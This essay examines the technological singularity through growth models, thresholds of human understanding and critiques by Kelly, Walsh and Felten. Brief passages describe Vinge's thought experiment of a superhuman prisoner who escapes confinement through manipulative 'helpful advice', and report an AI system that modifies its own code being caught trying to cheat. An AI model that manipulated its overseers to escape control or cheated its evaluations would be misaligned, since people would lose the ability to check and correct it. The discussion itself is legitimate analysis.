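As of late 2026, Vinge's thirty-year deadline passed more than three years ago, and his range of 2005 to 2030 has about four years left. The thirty-year prediction is hard to judge because it concerns the means to create superhuman intelligence, which people could have some time before they succeed. The range is easier to judge because it concerns the event itself, which Vinge described in 2010 as the creation of beings that "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". AI systems surpass people in many separate tasks, but nobody has shown that any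 system meets this description, so Vinge's forecast has neither come true nor failed. Altman used a looser standard when he said in July 2026 that the singularity is already under way.

### Finite, but infinite in appearance

Kurzweil had to be more explicit about infinity than Vinge because he is known for growth curves. In the *Epilogue* (2005) to *The Singularity Is Near*, he denies that his Singularity is a mathematical one or that it brings infinite levels of computation, memory or any other measurable attribute. He estimates that even a universe completely filled with intelligence would have a finite computing capacity. But he adds that to minds at the present human level, the capabilities of such an intelligence "may appear infinite for all practical purposes".

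So whether growth looks infinite depends on the observer as well as the curve. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of the same book, Kurzweil writes that growth rates will become so high that the curve looks vertical, but will stay finite. He writes that only people without technological enhancements will experience a rupture in history.

In the epilogue, Kurzweil blurs the distinction between a mathematical limit and a threshold of human understanding. He speculates that a future civilisation might spread into other universes and so exceed any finite level of intelligence, which he says is exactly what happens in a mathematical singularity. But an ordinary exponential also exceeds any finite level eventually. A mathematical limit requires a fixed date, and his speculation does not include one.

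If the curve has no special point, something else must make one stretch of it matter more than another. Kurzweil (2006) gives an example in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in a year, and then to 40,000 and 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 20, 40 and 80 million. The two stretches look identical on a logarithmic plot, but the second changed how people live because the network was by then large relative to the size of human society.

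Kurzweil also thinks people can see some way past the threshold. He argues in the *Epilogue* that physicists have drawn conclusions about the inside of black holes without visiting one, and that people today can likewise have meaningful insights into what follows the Singularity. In his reply to Kelly, he calls seeing past it difficult but not impossible. This is compatible with a threshold if people can understand the general patterns but not the details. An investor who doesn't understand the design of a single chip can still be confident that a chip maker will try to cut its costs. In the 1998 debate, the programmer Hal Finney made a similar point about ants, which can predict some aspects of human behaviour although human mental life is far beyond them.

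In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil repeats that rates of change will not become infinite, again calls the word "singularity" a metaphor and still expects the event around 2045. In 2006 the metaphor referred to the event horizon of a black hole, and expressly not to a point of infinity, but in 2024 it refers to the black hole's centre, where the normal laws of physics break down. He adds, however, that quantum mechanics does not allow a truly infinite mass. In the older book he stresses that people can reason about the Singularity, while in the newer one he says the metaphor fits because people at their current level of intelligence cannot comprehend so radical a shift.

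In the next sentence, however, Kurzweil says that people will enhance their own minds quickly enough to adapt. If he is right, the threshold moves. In the first section, a system that doubled its output every year overtook a human reviewer after 6.6 years. If the reviewer also doubled his capacity every two years, the system would need 13.3 years to overtake him. If he doubled it every year, the system would never overtake him. Kurzweil's threshold therefore applies only to people who improve more slowly than the machines.

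### Minds too deep and change too fast

*The Six Epochs* defines the Singularity as a period when technological change will be so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. Later in the chapter, Kurzweil imagines 1,000 scientists who are each 1,000 times more intelligent than today's and think 1,000 times faster, so that a year would be like a millennium to them. That comparison depends only on their speed. Their intelligence would affect what they could think of in that time, so the example gives two different explanations for why people can't follow them.

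In 1993 Vinge distinguished a human-like mind that merely runs faster, which he called "weak superhumanity", from a mind that is better in kind, which he called "strong superhumanity". He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. In 1998 he applied the same distinction to uploads, which are copies of human minds running on computers. A faster upload would look superhuman from outside, but the copied mind would not have become much greater.

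An engineer who thinks a million times faster than a human completes a year's work in 32 seconds. A human colleague who needs a year to retrace that work can understand all of it, but by then the fast engineer has done another million years of work. She could understand any part of it, but there is too much for her to get through. A strongly superhuman engineer might produce just one design a year, and the human colleague might never grasp the idea behind it.

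In the closing section of the 1993 essay, Vinge suggests how strongly superhuman minds could differ in kind from human ones. They would share thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows. Parts of one mind could be copied into another, and minds could merge, grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. Vinge thought this would contradict people's most basic ideas of what a self is. These are speculations, but they describe a difference that more time would not obviously overcome.

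One way to tell depth from pace is to imagine stopping the machine and giving people as long as they want to study what it did. If they eventually understand it, the problem was pace. Slowing the machine down or hiring more people to share the work helps with a problem of pace, but not with one of depth.

Events can also move too fast for people to follow without involving minds they cannot understand, and the reverse is possible too. Vinge distinguished between a hard takeoff, a transition to superhuman control that takes a few hundred hours, and a soft takeoff, which takes decades and perhaps more than a century. In a soft takeoff, people might keep up with events for years and still encounter minds they cannot understand. In a hard takeoff driven only by weak superhumanity, they would fall behind within days, although they could understand each step.

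Hanson thought the radical part of Vinge's claim was its timing. He wrote that many people accept that minds could change beyond recognition over a billion years, but that Vinge expected this within a few years and offered no analysis to support it. In an article that Gizmodo quotes, Vinge considered a hard takeoff possible because of the speed at which malicious software such as the Slammer worm spreads and, again, because of the rise of humans among the animals. A worm spreads by copying itself, without inventing anything, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast research could go.

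People also have some control over the pace. The New Republic's *The Prophet* quotes a passage from Kurzweil's 2024 book in which he expects "stunning rates of progress" from removing humans from the loop of AI development, because computers are so much faster. Developers who keep humans in the loop would give up some of this speed, which would reduce the problem.

### Four ways understanding can fail

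People can fail to understand a system because of its depth or its pace. They may lose the ability to predict what it will do, explain why it works, check whether its output is right, or keep up with the volume of output. All four failures happen in daily life, and each can happen without the others.

Nobody can predict the numbers in a fair lottery draw, but the process that produces them is easy to explain. Air blows the balls around until some drop out. Anyone can check a ticket against the result, and people can keep up with one draw a week.

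For most of the twentieth century, doctors could predict that aspirin would bring down a fever and could check the result with a thermometer, but they could not explain how the drug worked. The pharmacologist John Vane worked that out in 1971.

A driver who pays for new brake fluid may be able to predict and understand the work but not check it. She knows that the garage will recommend a change every two years, and she knows this is because old fluid absorbs water, which can boil under hard braking. But without a testing kit, she cannot tell whether the mechanic changed the fluid.

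A clerk who receives 200 routine invoices a day and needs five minutes to check each one can check only 96 in an eight-hour day. More than half go through unread, even though he knows what to expect on an invoice, what each line means and how to find a mistake.

The clerk's case shows how one failure can lead to another. If the clerk doesn't read an invoice, it also goes unchecked, however simple it is. Anyone asking whether people can check AI's work therefore has to say whether they mean a single output or all of it.

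Vinge and Kurzweil write about different failures at different times. Discarding a model of the world mainly means losing the ability to predict, while Vinge's "less understandable" progress is a problem of explanation. Kurzweil's question of whether people can think fast enough to keep up is about pace.

The ability to check a machine's results gets less attention, but it matters most to anyone who wants to use AI safely. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results before using them. His plan works even if nobody can predict or explain such machines, as long as people can still check their results. Vinge replied with a thought experiment about a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his guards. Over what feels to him like years, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happens to set him free.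 Vinge assumes that the guards cannot recognise the trap in the advice. Both men expected superhuman machines, but they disagreed about which abilities people would keep.

### One curve and four dates

Each failure has its own threshold. Suppose people lose the ability to predict a system's behaviour when its capability measure reaches 4 times the starting level, to explain that behaviour at 64 times, to keep pace with the system at 100 times and to check its output at 1,024 times. These levels are invented, and with a real system people could lose the four abilities in a different order. The table shows when each of the three growth curves from the first section would reach these levels.

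| Failure | Level | Linear: 1 + t | Exponential: 2^t | Hyperbolic: 10/(10 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | 4 | Year 3 | Year 2 | Year 7.5 |
| Explain | 64 | Year 63 | Year 6 | Year 9.84 |
| Keep pace | 100 | Year 99 | Year 6.6 | Year 9.90 |
| Check | 1,024 | Year 1,023 | Year 10 | Year 9.99 |

All the curves, including the straight line, cross every threshold. This is the main advantage of a threshold over a mathematical limit, which requires the growth exponent to stay above 1. A threshold can also be crossed when growth has a ceiling. If growth stopped at 50 times the starting level, people would lose the ability to predict the system but keep the other three abilities.

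The dates of these failures depend heavily on the curve. On the hyperbola, people lose all four abilities within two and a half years, and the last three within eight weeks, so it hardly matters which failure defines the singularity. The failures spread over eight years on the exponential and over a thousand years on the straight line, where the first two are at least a lifetime apart.

Vinge described how progress might follow the slowest curve. In his 2003 comments, he gave what he considered the strongest argument against the singularity, that people may be unable to organise powerful hardware into anything superhuman. He proposed a half-joking law, Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, under which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. The logarithm of an exponential is a straight line, so if hardware power doubled every year, software would improve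 by the same amount each year. In 1998 he had ranked a failure to manage software complexity as the second most likely outcome, behind a very hard takeoff.

Because the threshold view does not depend on any particular growth curve, it lacks the date that an equation with a limit provides. The threshold has to be derived from facts about human minds, and supporters of the view must provide two things that no growth model supplies.

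Anyone arguing for such a threshold needs a reason to think it exists. The comparison with animals shows that one species can be permanently unable to understand another. It doesn't show that there is a similar limit for humans, who can write down their reasoning and build instruments to extend it. It is easier to argue that change could become too fast for people to follow, since a person can read only so many pages a day. But claiming that reading speed is limited is much more modest than claiming that a mind could be as far above us as we are above flatworms.

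The other is a way to find the boundary. Vinge's range of years is an estimate of when superhuman minds will arrive, and understanding might fail at a different time. He also listed symptoms to watch for, such as automation taking over higher and higher-level jobs and radical ideas becoming commonplace sooner. He recalled that an idea might take decades to spread when he began writing, but by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he admitted that his ageing imagination might explain the difference. These symptoms measure how fast the world changes, and it can change fast in ways that everyone understands. Vinge also wrote that science-fiction writers had felt "an opaque wall across the future" in the decades before his essay, which would mean that prediction was already failing when computers were far less capable than a human brain.

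The threshold also differs from person to person. Brand expected that rapid change might leave the world comprehensible only to those near the leading edge of technology, in which case a specialist would cross the threshold later than her neighbour. Tools widen the difference. Vinge guessed in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test then existing. If the test of understanding allows such help, a person reaches the threshold later than she would with only a pencil, and later still whenever the workstation improves.

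## The case that no moment is special

If better tools and training postpone the threshold, then the timing of the singularity depends partly on the observer. Some critics go further and argue that there is no such event. From every point on an exponential curve, the stretch ahead looks steep and the stretch behind looks almost flat. On this view, people who predict a mathematical limit or a threshold of human understanding have mistaken that appearance for an event that will happen at a particular time.

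### Why the singularity always seems near

Kevin Kelly, whose criticism Kurzweil answered in 2006, made this argument in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on his website, The Technium. He notes that exponential curves are self-similar, so they look nearly vertical at whatever date the plot ends. Kelly imagines Benjamin Franklin drawing such a chart in 1800 (Franklin died in 1790) and concluding that the singularity was about to arrive. People would have concluded the same when cities appeared or when radio was new. Kelly calls the singularity a "traveling mirage" and expects charts in the year 3006 to show it still just ahead.

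Kelly's main example is a chart by Kurzweil in which major events in evolution and technology follow one another at ever shorter intervals. Both axes are logarithmic, and the time axis counts back from the present. Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years short of the present. The writer Kevin Drum extended it and found that it put the singularity at the present day. Kurzweil called this extension "utterly invalid" because the time axis is logarithmic. The objection is fair, since a line extended to the end of such an axis always reaches the year in which it was drawn. But the objection also supports Kelly, because it means the chart cannot give a date for the singularity.

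The chart may not even show acceleration. If a historian picks one milestone each from 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years ago, the gaps between them are 90, 900 and 9,000 years, which form a straight line on this kind of chart whatever the real pace of events. A historian who chose the same way in 1800 would have got the same line. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, repeats a warning by fellow AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber about data selection in Kurzweil's plots.

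Kelly's argument is weaker where it assumes that the growth rate has always been the same. Hutter also quotes Robin Hanson's estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. On a logarithmic plot, these are three straight lines of very different steepness. Unlike the knee of an exponential, the bends between them stay in place however far the plot is extended. Hanson thinks superhuman machines could bring a similar jump, to a doubling every month or even every week, which would add another bend at a fixed position.

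### Changes that nobody notices

Kelly considers another argument more important: people inside a transition cannot perceive it. He tells a story about cavemen around a fire, one of whom announces that they are talking. The others ask him what he means, without noticing that they are using words to do so. The blog post *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (2004) also uses language as an example. It argues that a person without language could not have understood poetry, however patiently someone explained it, but that nobody can name the exact moment when language became rich enough for Shakespeare.

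But language presumably took many generations to develop, and an AI transition might not. In a comment under that post, Brian Atkins objected that after a hard takeoff people could look back and identify the 75.8 hours in which things changed.

Gradual causes can also have sudden effects. A lake may cool by a fraction of a degree an hour for days and then freeze. When Kelly republished his essay in early 2026, a reader objected that a quantity can change smoothly while the rules governing a system change abruptly. Someone who was evidently Kelly accepted the point in a reply, saying he had confused such a phase transition with an intelligence explosion and agreeing that one could come "any day now". The concession doesn't affect his argument about exponential curves, but it allows for special moments that the curve doesn't show.

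### Whether the human level is special

Vinge and Kendiukhov put the decisive change at the moment when machines overtake humans. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, asks why the human level should matter. Intelligence ranges from cockroaches through mice to people, and people differ too, so it is unclear whether runaway growth is supposed to begin when machines pass the average person or the cleverest one who ever lived. Copernicus and Darwin showed that humans are less special than they had thought, and Walsh expects AI to do the same.

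The usual answer is that humans are the only animals able to design new intelligence. Walsh replies that this assumes people are clever enough to build a machine that can start a singularity, which is what the argument was supposed to show. Kelly has the same doubt. A chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant but cannot make a mind smarter than its own. Humans might have the same limit, or they might be able to build minds equal to their own but no better.

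Kurzweil answered that only a few tens of thousands of bytes of genetic information separate humans from their primate ancestors. This information accounts for a larger skull and cerebral cortex and a thumb that can handle objects properly, and these changes were enough to make technology possible. If he is right, a small step on a continuous scale can have enormous consequences. That is a good reply to the claim that no level is special, but it doesn't show that people can build their own successors.

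Walsh accepts that there may be a tipping point at some other level of intelligence. He also predicted in 2016 that AI would become superhuman in 30 or 40 years. But he doubts that runaway growth would follow.

### A horizon that moves with the observer

Calculus was at the edge of mathematics in the 1680s, and schools now teach it to teenagers. If people learn, build better instruments and perhaps enhance their own brains, the boundary of what they can understand moves ahead of them. The blog post *The event horizon is near* compares this to a black hole, whose event horizon looks like a singularity to an observer outside but always seems further down to one falling in. The comparison is imperfect, because a traveller who falls into a real black hole does cross the horizon.

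Suppose people can understand technology up to 100 times as capable as what they use. The table shows how many years ahead this horizon lies for people who always use the latest technology and for people who stay at the level of year 0.

| Observer | Growth curve | In year 0 | In year 5 | In year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps up | Exponential: 2^t | 6.6 years | 6.6 years | 6.6 years |
| Stays at the year 0 level | Exponential: 2^t | 6.6 years | 1.6 years | Crossed 2.4 years ago |
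| Keeps up | Hyperbolic: 10/(10 − t) | 9.9 years | 4.95 years | 0.99 years |
| Stays at the year 0 level | Hyperbolic: 10/(10 − t) | 9.9 years | 4.9 years | 0.9 years |

If growth is exponential, people who keep up with their machines never get closer to the horizon, which is the mirage Kelly describes, while those who stay behind cross it in the seventh year. If growth is hyperbolic, both groups approach the horizon, and keeping up makes almost no difference. The moving-horizon argument therefore holds only if growth stays exponential and people improve as fast as their machines.

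Hutter doubts that people could improve that fast for long. He argues that the capacity of a human brain is bounded, even if it is linked directly to a computer. An augmented brain might grow explosively, but the growth would be in the artificial part, and the biological part would eventually become superfluous.

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes what happened in chess after machines began to beat people. For a while, a person and a machine working together could still beat a machine playing alone. Then the person no longer added anything. If the same happens in science, a team of people and machines could go on understanding new results after its human members no longer understood them.

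### What outsiders and insiders would see

Hutter also examined what different observers would experience if computing power went to infinity in finite time. He thinks physics will probably prevent this, but computers could still improve enormously before they reach physical limits. He distinguishes insiders, who are intelligent programs living in a simulated world, from outsiders, who are ordinary humans watching from the real one.

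For a while, outsiders can record what the insiders do and study it in slow motion, with a growing delay. Eventually their recording equipment also becomes too slow, and they can monitor only coarse statistical properties of the machines. Data compression hides even more, because maximally compressed information looks exactly like random noise. Hutter expects that outsiders would no longer connect what they see with intelligence and would see only an interesting physical phenomenon, like a black hole viewed from a safe distance. This assumes that a fixed amount of matter is turned into ever better computers. If the simulated world instead expands by turning more and more matter into computers, outsiders have to compete with it for resources and can probably only flee.

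Insiders might notice nothing, because if their minds and surroundings speed up together, life continues at its usual pace and only the outside world seems to slow down. Suppose their speed follows the hyperbola 10/(10 − t), where t is outside time in years. They have lived through 46 years of their own time by outside year 9.9 and 92 by year 9.999, and the total grows without bound as year 10 approaches. Measured in their own time, their speed grows exponentially, doubling every 6.9 years, with no special moment corresponding to the mathematical limit in outside time.

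Hutter concludes that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion. An agent whose environment speeds up equally makes the same decisions as before, only sooner. If the agent alone speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation and should decide better, though the small amount of information it receives may limit the improvement. Extra computing power could also go into more individuals instead of faster ones. No individual would become much more intelligent, but the society might, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant. Hutter therefore suggests that an intelligence explosion might happen without anyone being able to observe it.

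Even if insiders find their lives unremarkable, outsiders still lose the ability to understand them. A human whose brain stays as it is has a fixed limit on what she can understand. But intelligence may have an upper bound, as it does in noughts and crosses, where nobody can beat perfect play. If it does, and humans are not far below that bound, Hutter says outsiders could still understand the insiders' world by watching it in slow motion. He considers this unlikely, since there is no good reason to think humans are near the top of the scale.

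### Ordinary growth and ordinary surprise

One of Walsh's self-described mathematical quibbles is that many proponents of a singularity argue only for exponential growth, which has no mathematical singularity. This quibble doesn't apply to the models of Solomonoff and Kendiukhov, which are hyperbolic.

The other quibble is harder to answer. Whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale, because exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Hutter shows that a change of scale can even create a singularity. Suppose perfect chess counts as an intelligence of 1, and the best program's score, I, rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a year. If intelligence is measured as 1/(1 − I) instead, the same programs' scores go to infinity at the end of the year.

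Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, also uses chess as his main example. Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* (2018) quotes his observation that the ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, even though computing power and algorithm performance grew exponentially. In a post for Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, he finds it plausible that designing machines has similar diminishing returns. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it will be roughly proportional to T log T after time T, so it increases only about 2.2-fold between T = 1,000 and T = 2,000. Felten thinks those who predict an explosion have to explain why machine design would be different, and Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, likewise calls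 their growth assumptions undersupported.

However, the chess example is vulnerable to Walsh's objection about scales. A lead of 100 rating points gives a player an expected score of 64 per cent, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. A program that gains the same number of points each year therefore improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Felten himself warns in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* that measuring intelligence numerically to support claims of exponential growth is full of complications. Claims that intelligence grows linearly face the same difficulty.

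Felten sees no theoretical basis for a literal singularity. He writes in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that exponential growth is common but that virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially over time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed this in a comment under the post, noting that population growth had risen from 0.001 per cent a year to 1 per cent over the long run. Christiano agreed that growth rates cannot rise for ever, but he thought most people would call it a singularity if they rose very much. He asked whether there is still room for growth of 10 or 100 per cent a year.

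The threshold view faces a similar objection if its test is unpredictability. Nobody can say what share prices or the weather will be on a given day next year, so by that test markets and the weather are already singularities. But people can predict both within limits. A meteorologist can't forecast the temperature in Cairo on a particular day next July but can rule out snow. Vinge claims that after the singularity people won't even know what to rule out.

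Others place the singularity in the past. Cosma Shalizi, whom The New Atlantis quotes, lists some of its supposed signs, including unpredictable exponential growth, a disorienting transformation of human life and the fusion of people with machines. He finds all of them in the Industrial Revolution and concludes that the singularity was over by the end of 1918. According to SF Encyclopedia, some people similarly suggest that earlier versions of our culture could not have predicted today's networked world. These examples are a good reason to doubt that AI would bring the first singularity. They give less support to the idea that no moment is special, since growth did speed up in the period Shalizi describes.

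### An event horizon already behind us

Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, combines the gradual view with the claim that the takeoff has started. He declares people past the event horizon but remarks that the world is so far much less weird than it seems it should be. He attributes this to how quickly people get used to things. People amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. Like Kelly, he describes progress as a smooth exponential that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. He invites readers to compare how a 2020 prediction of something close to human-level AI by 2025 would have sounded with what those five years were like.

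Yet the essay also gives a reason to doubt that progress will stay exponential. Altman calls the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and writes that progress will be quite different if researchers can do a decade's work in a year or a month. Progress would then be faster than exponential, and people might not be able to keep up even if the curve were smooth.

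Mowshowitz calls the present the "calm before the storm". Altman writes reassuringly that in the 2030s people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz points out that people did all this in 1000 BCE, so one can infer little from it about how different the world will be. He also objects to Altman's claim that people can adapt to almost anything, because they cannot adapt to something that kills them, or learn to compete with something sufficiently more capable than they are.

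In Fortune, the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2025) was more sympathetic, writing that Altman may be right about the event horizon but that it remains to be seen whether the singularity will be gentle. He cited researchers who had caught the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI system that modifies its own code, trying to cheat.

Others made similar statements in 2026, as Altman did in July. *Welcome to April 27, 2026* (The Innermost Loop, 2026) declared that "the Singularity is the weather now, not the forecast" and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was most surprised by how long the era of roughly human-level AI has lasted, three to five years so far. In *Peri-Singular*, Pesce describes people as living in the transition between a time when a singularity was unthinkable and a time when nobody will be able to conceive of anything else. He still accepts Vinge's description of him as a "Gradualist",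 but a singularity appears inevitable to him.

Gradual change can still produce something that people at the start would not understand. Every generation between Latin and modern French could talk to its parents, and no date separates the two languages, but an ancient Roman couldn't follow a conversation in Paris today.

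## Can AI progress reach a limit in finite time?

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, an expert in cybernetics at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an article in *Science* whose title said that human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. As of early October 2026, that date is five weeks away and the world has about 8.3 billion people. The article's equation has the same form as the hyperbolic models of AI, so how well it worked and why it stopped working are relevant to those models.

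### A curve that fitted two thousand years

Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply more slowly as they crowd one another. Von Foerster and his students thought humans might be different, because people can communicate and form coalitions. A larger population might then solve its problems better and grow faster. They let the growth rate per person rise with a power of the population N:

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

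The solution is a hyperbola,

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where t₀ is the date of the limit, which they named doomsday. They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and looked for the constants that fitted best. Doomsday came out at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, with k = 0.99 and K = 179 billion. The growth exponent p is 1 + 1/k, or about 2.01. Because k is almost 1, the formula roughly amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left. Its typical error on the 24 estimates was about 7 per cent.

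The exact day was partly a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) points out. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he didn't really believe in an infinite population. But he and his students defended the mathematics against critics, and for decades its predictions held up well.

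| Date | Years left | Population on the curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 67 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1987 | 39 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 2023 | 3.4 | 54 billion | 8.0 billion |
| July 2026 | 0.37 | about 470 billion | 8.3 billion |

The last figure is the United Nations estimate given in Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*. The US Census Bureau's estimate is slightly lower, at 8.2 billion, and according to Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026) the bureau expects 9 billion by 2039, which implies growth of about 0.7 per cent a year. On the curve, the growth rate in July 2026 was about 265 per cent a year. Even if doomsday were at the late end of the forecast's margin of error, in 2032, population should now be growing by about 17 per cent a year.

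Population growth fell below the rate in von Foerster's equation long before the population itself fell below the curve. The equation called for growth of 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 2 per cent in 1977 and 2.9 per cent in 1993. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the early 1960s and then declined. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen remarks in 24ur's *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, a Slovenian news report, that von Foerster's picture was right just when it stopped being right, and that nobody knew it then. Because the population had earlier grown faster than the equation predicted, it stayed above the curve for years after its growth slowed. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) dates the shortfall from about 1993, some thirty years after growth peaked. In the meantime, *Science* published two follow-ups, which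 Stuart Umpleby's website lists as "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987).

Birth rates fell from an average of four children per woman in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 today, according to Rhein-Zeitung. Von Foerster's equation did not account for people choosing smaller families as they became richer. According to Nautilus's summary of his new essay in *Science*, the economist Javier Birchenall thinks von Foerster's modelling was sound but that he mistook the conditions of his own time for permanent ones. Birchenall adds that someone in 200 BCE who extended the trend of the Neolithic, the age of early farming, would also have overestimated growth, expecting today's population by the year 1000.

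Even a good fit leaves the date uncertain. rf.mokslasplius.lt's *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the constants, and shows that a doomsday around 2100 with k = 1.17 also fits reasonably well. Von Foerster and his students estimated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They took the shrinking error as a sign that their own date was reliable. But each prediction assumes that growth stays on the same curve, and data from before 1960 could not test whether it would do so afterwards.

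### Growth in steps

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) traces hyperbolic growth to combining existing things. If new people come from pairs of existing people, growth is proportional to the number of possible pairs, N(N − 1)/2. For large N this is close to N²/2, so p = 2 and N reaches infinity at a finite date. If new inventions can come from any combination of existing ones, the number of combinations roughly doubles with each addition, and a continuous version of the model also reaches infinity at a finite date.

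They argue that the infinity comes from treating time as continuous. Real systems grow in steps, and a model that adds a finite amount at each step is finite after any number of steps. The population equation can be recalculated with people multiplying at von Foerster's rate, but only once every 25 years, and with k rounded to 1. Starting from 2.8 billion in 1960, the population is 3.9 billion in 1985, 6.0 billion in 2010, 11 billion in 2035 and 28 billion in 2060. It is still finite after November 2026, when the original equation reaches infinity. The resemblance to the real figures up to 2010 is a coincidence, because the stepped model keeps accelerating while actual growth has slowed, but the calculation shows how much the date depends on the assumption that growth compounds continuously.

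Bellina and colleagues also doubt that the date of a limit gives warning of a slowdown. Their equations leave out shortages of land and food and falling birth rates, so the date can't be used to predict when these will take effect. Sandberg and Sornette, by contrast, think a singularity in a model foreshadows a change of regime. Population growth partly supports both sides. Even if the continuous equation had been exactly right, growth had to leave the curve before November 2026. It did, but more than sixty years early, so the date was of little use as a warning. Bellina and colleagues consider the match between one fitted limit for economic growth, in 2005, and the financial crisis of 2008 a coincidence. They also repeat the 1960 article's figures for Charlemagne and Napoleon, but present these margins of error as how far ahead each would have placed doomsday.

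The one technological record they examine has no finite-time limit. The number of US patents has grown exponentially since about 1860, while the number of technology codes grew roughly linearly until 1980. These codes are categories that describe what an invention uses. They treat each patent as a combination of codes, so a linear increase in codes yields an exponential increase in patents. Patents don't create new codes in this model, so combination alone is enough for fast growth. A finite-time limit also requires the results of combination to become things that people can combine.

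### Faster than exponential, with no limit

Toby Ord's Forethought paper, published in August 2026, applies the same distinction between steps and continuous growth to AI. He starts with continuous growth and uses the test that separates Moravec's growth laws, under which a law dA/dt = f(A) has a limit if the integral of 1/f(A) is finite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition and adds that f(A) must stay positive at every level above the present one, since otherwise growth would stall.

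Most models use a power of A, and with a power every curve that grows faster than an exponential also has a limit. Ord's main counterexample is close to the one Moravec found:

dA/dt = A log A

Here the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A. The integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which has no upper bound but increases extremely slowly. At A = 10^100 it is only 5.4. If A starts at 2.72 and time is measured in years, A is about 15 after one year, 1,600 after two, 530 million after three and 5 × 10^23 after four. Growth this fast would overwhelm anyone trying to keep up, but A remains finite at every date.

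Such a law could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A, because researchers benefit a little from one another's work. Ord considers this plausible, but the zone between exponential growth and a finite-time limit is narrow in continuous models, and a slight increase in the difficulty of finding ideas would push growth out of it. He thinks the zone would matter little if A log A were the only example, but it becomes important once the model includes the time each round of improvement takes.

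### Why the cycles must shrink to nothing

AI systems improve their successors in discrete steps. People or AI systems must design, train and deploy each successor before it can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, diseases and nuclear chain reactions.

If each cycle takes the same time, capability cannot become infinite in finite time, however large the gains. Only finitely many cycles fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. For example, if capability A starts at 1 and the gain equals A², the continuous version reaches infinity after one year. With one cycle a year, A is 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. After ten years it has 209 digits but is still finite. Capability also stays finite if cycles get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, and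 in continuous models with a fixed delay, where today's growth depends on the capability of, say, six months ago.

To get a limit, the cycles must become shorter and shorter without end, and quickly enough. Let Tₙ be the duration of cycle n and ΔAₙ the gain in it. Ord's singularity theorem says that A reaches infinity in finite time if, and only if,

ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite

The condition on the durations guarantees that infinitely many cycles finish before some date. The condition on the gains guarantees that the gains add up to more than any finite number. Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other.

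A process can reach a limit in finite time even if each cycle adds little capability. Suppose that the first cycle takes a year, each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, and every cycle adds 1 to a capability that starts at 1. The durations add up to ten years and the gains have no finite sum, so capability grows without bound as the ten-year mark approaches. For most of that time, the process doesn't look explosive. After 100 cycles, capability is only 101, and a little over two hours remain before the limit.

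In one of Ord's examples, a far more powerful process still does not make A infinite in finite time. Its cycles take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A is 2 after the first cycle, then 8, then 2,048. After the fourth, just over two years from the start, it has 620 digits. The cycle lengths, like the same series of doubling times in the first section, have no finite sum, so A stays finite forever.

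Ord concludes that whether progress reaches a limit in finite time depends almost entirely on how the cycles shorten and hardly at all on how much each cycle achieves. This is easy to miss in data because researchers usually report doubling times, which mix the two. For example, a company might release one AI system a year, with capabilities of 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Averaged over each year, the doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, then 3, then 1½. The company's progress doesn't reach a limit in finite time because every cycle still takes a year, even though the doubling times halve like the series in Solomonoff's argument, which has a finite sum.

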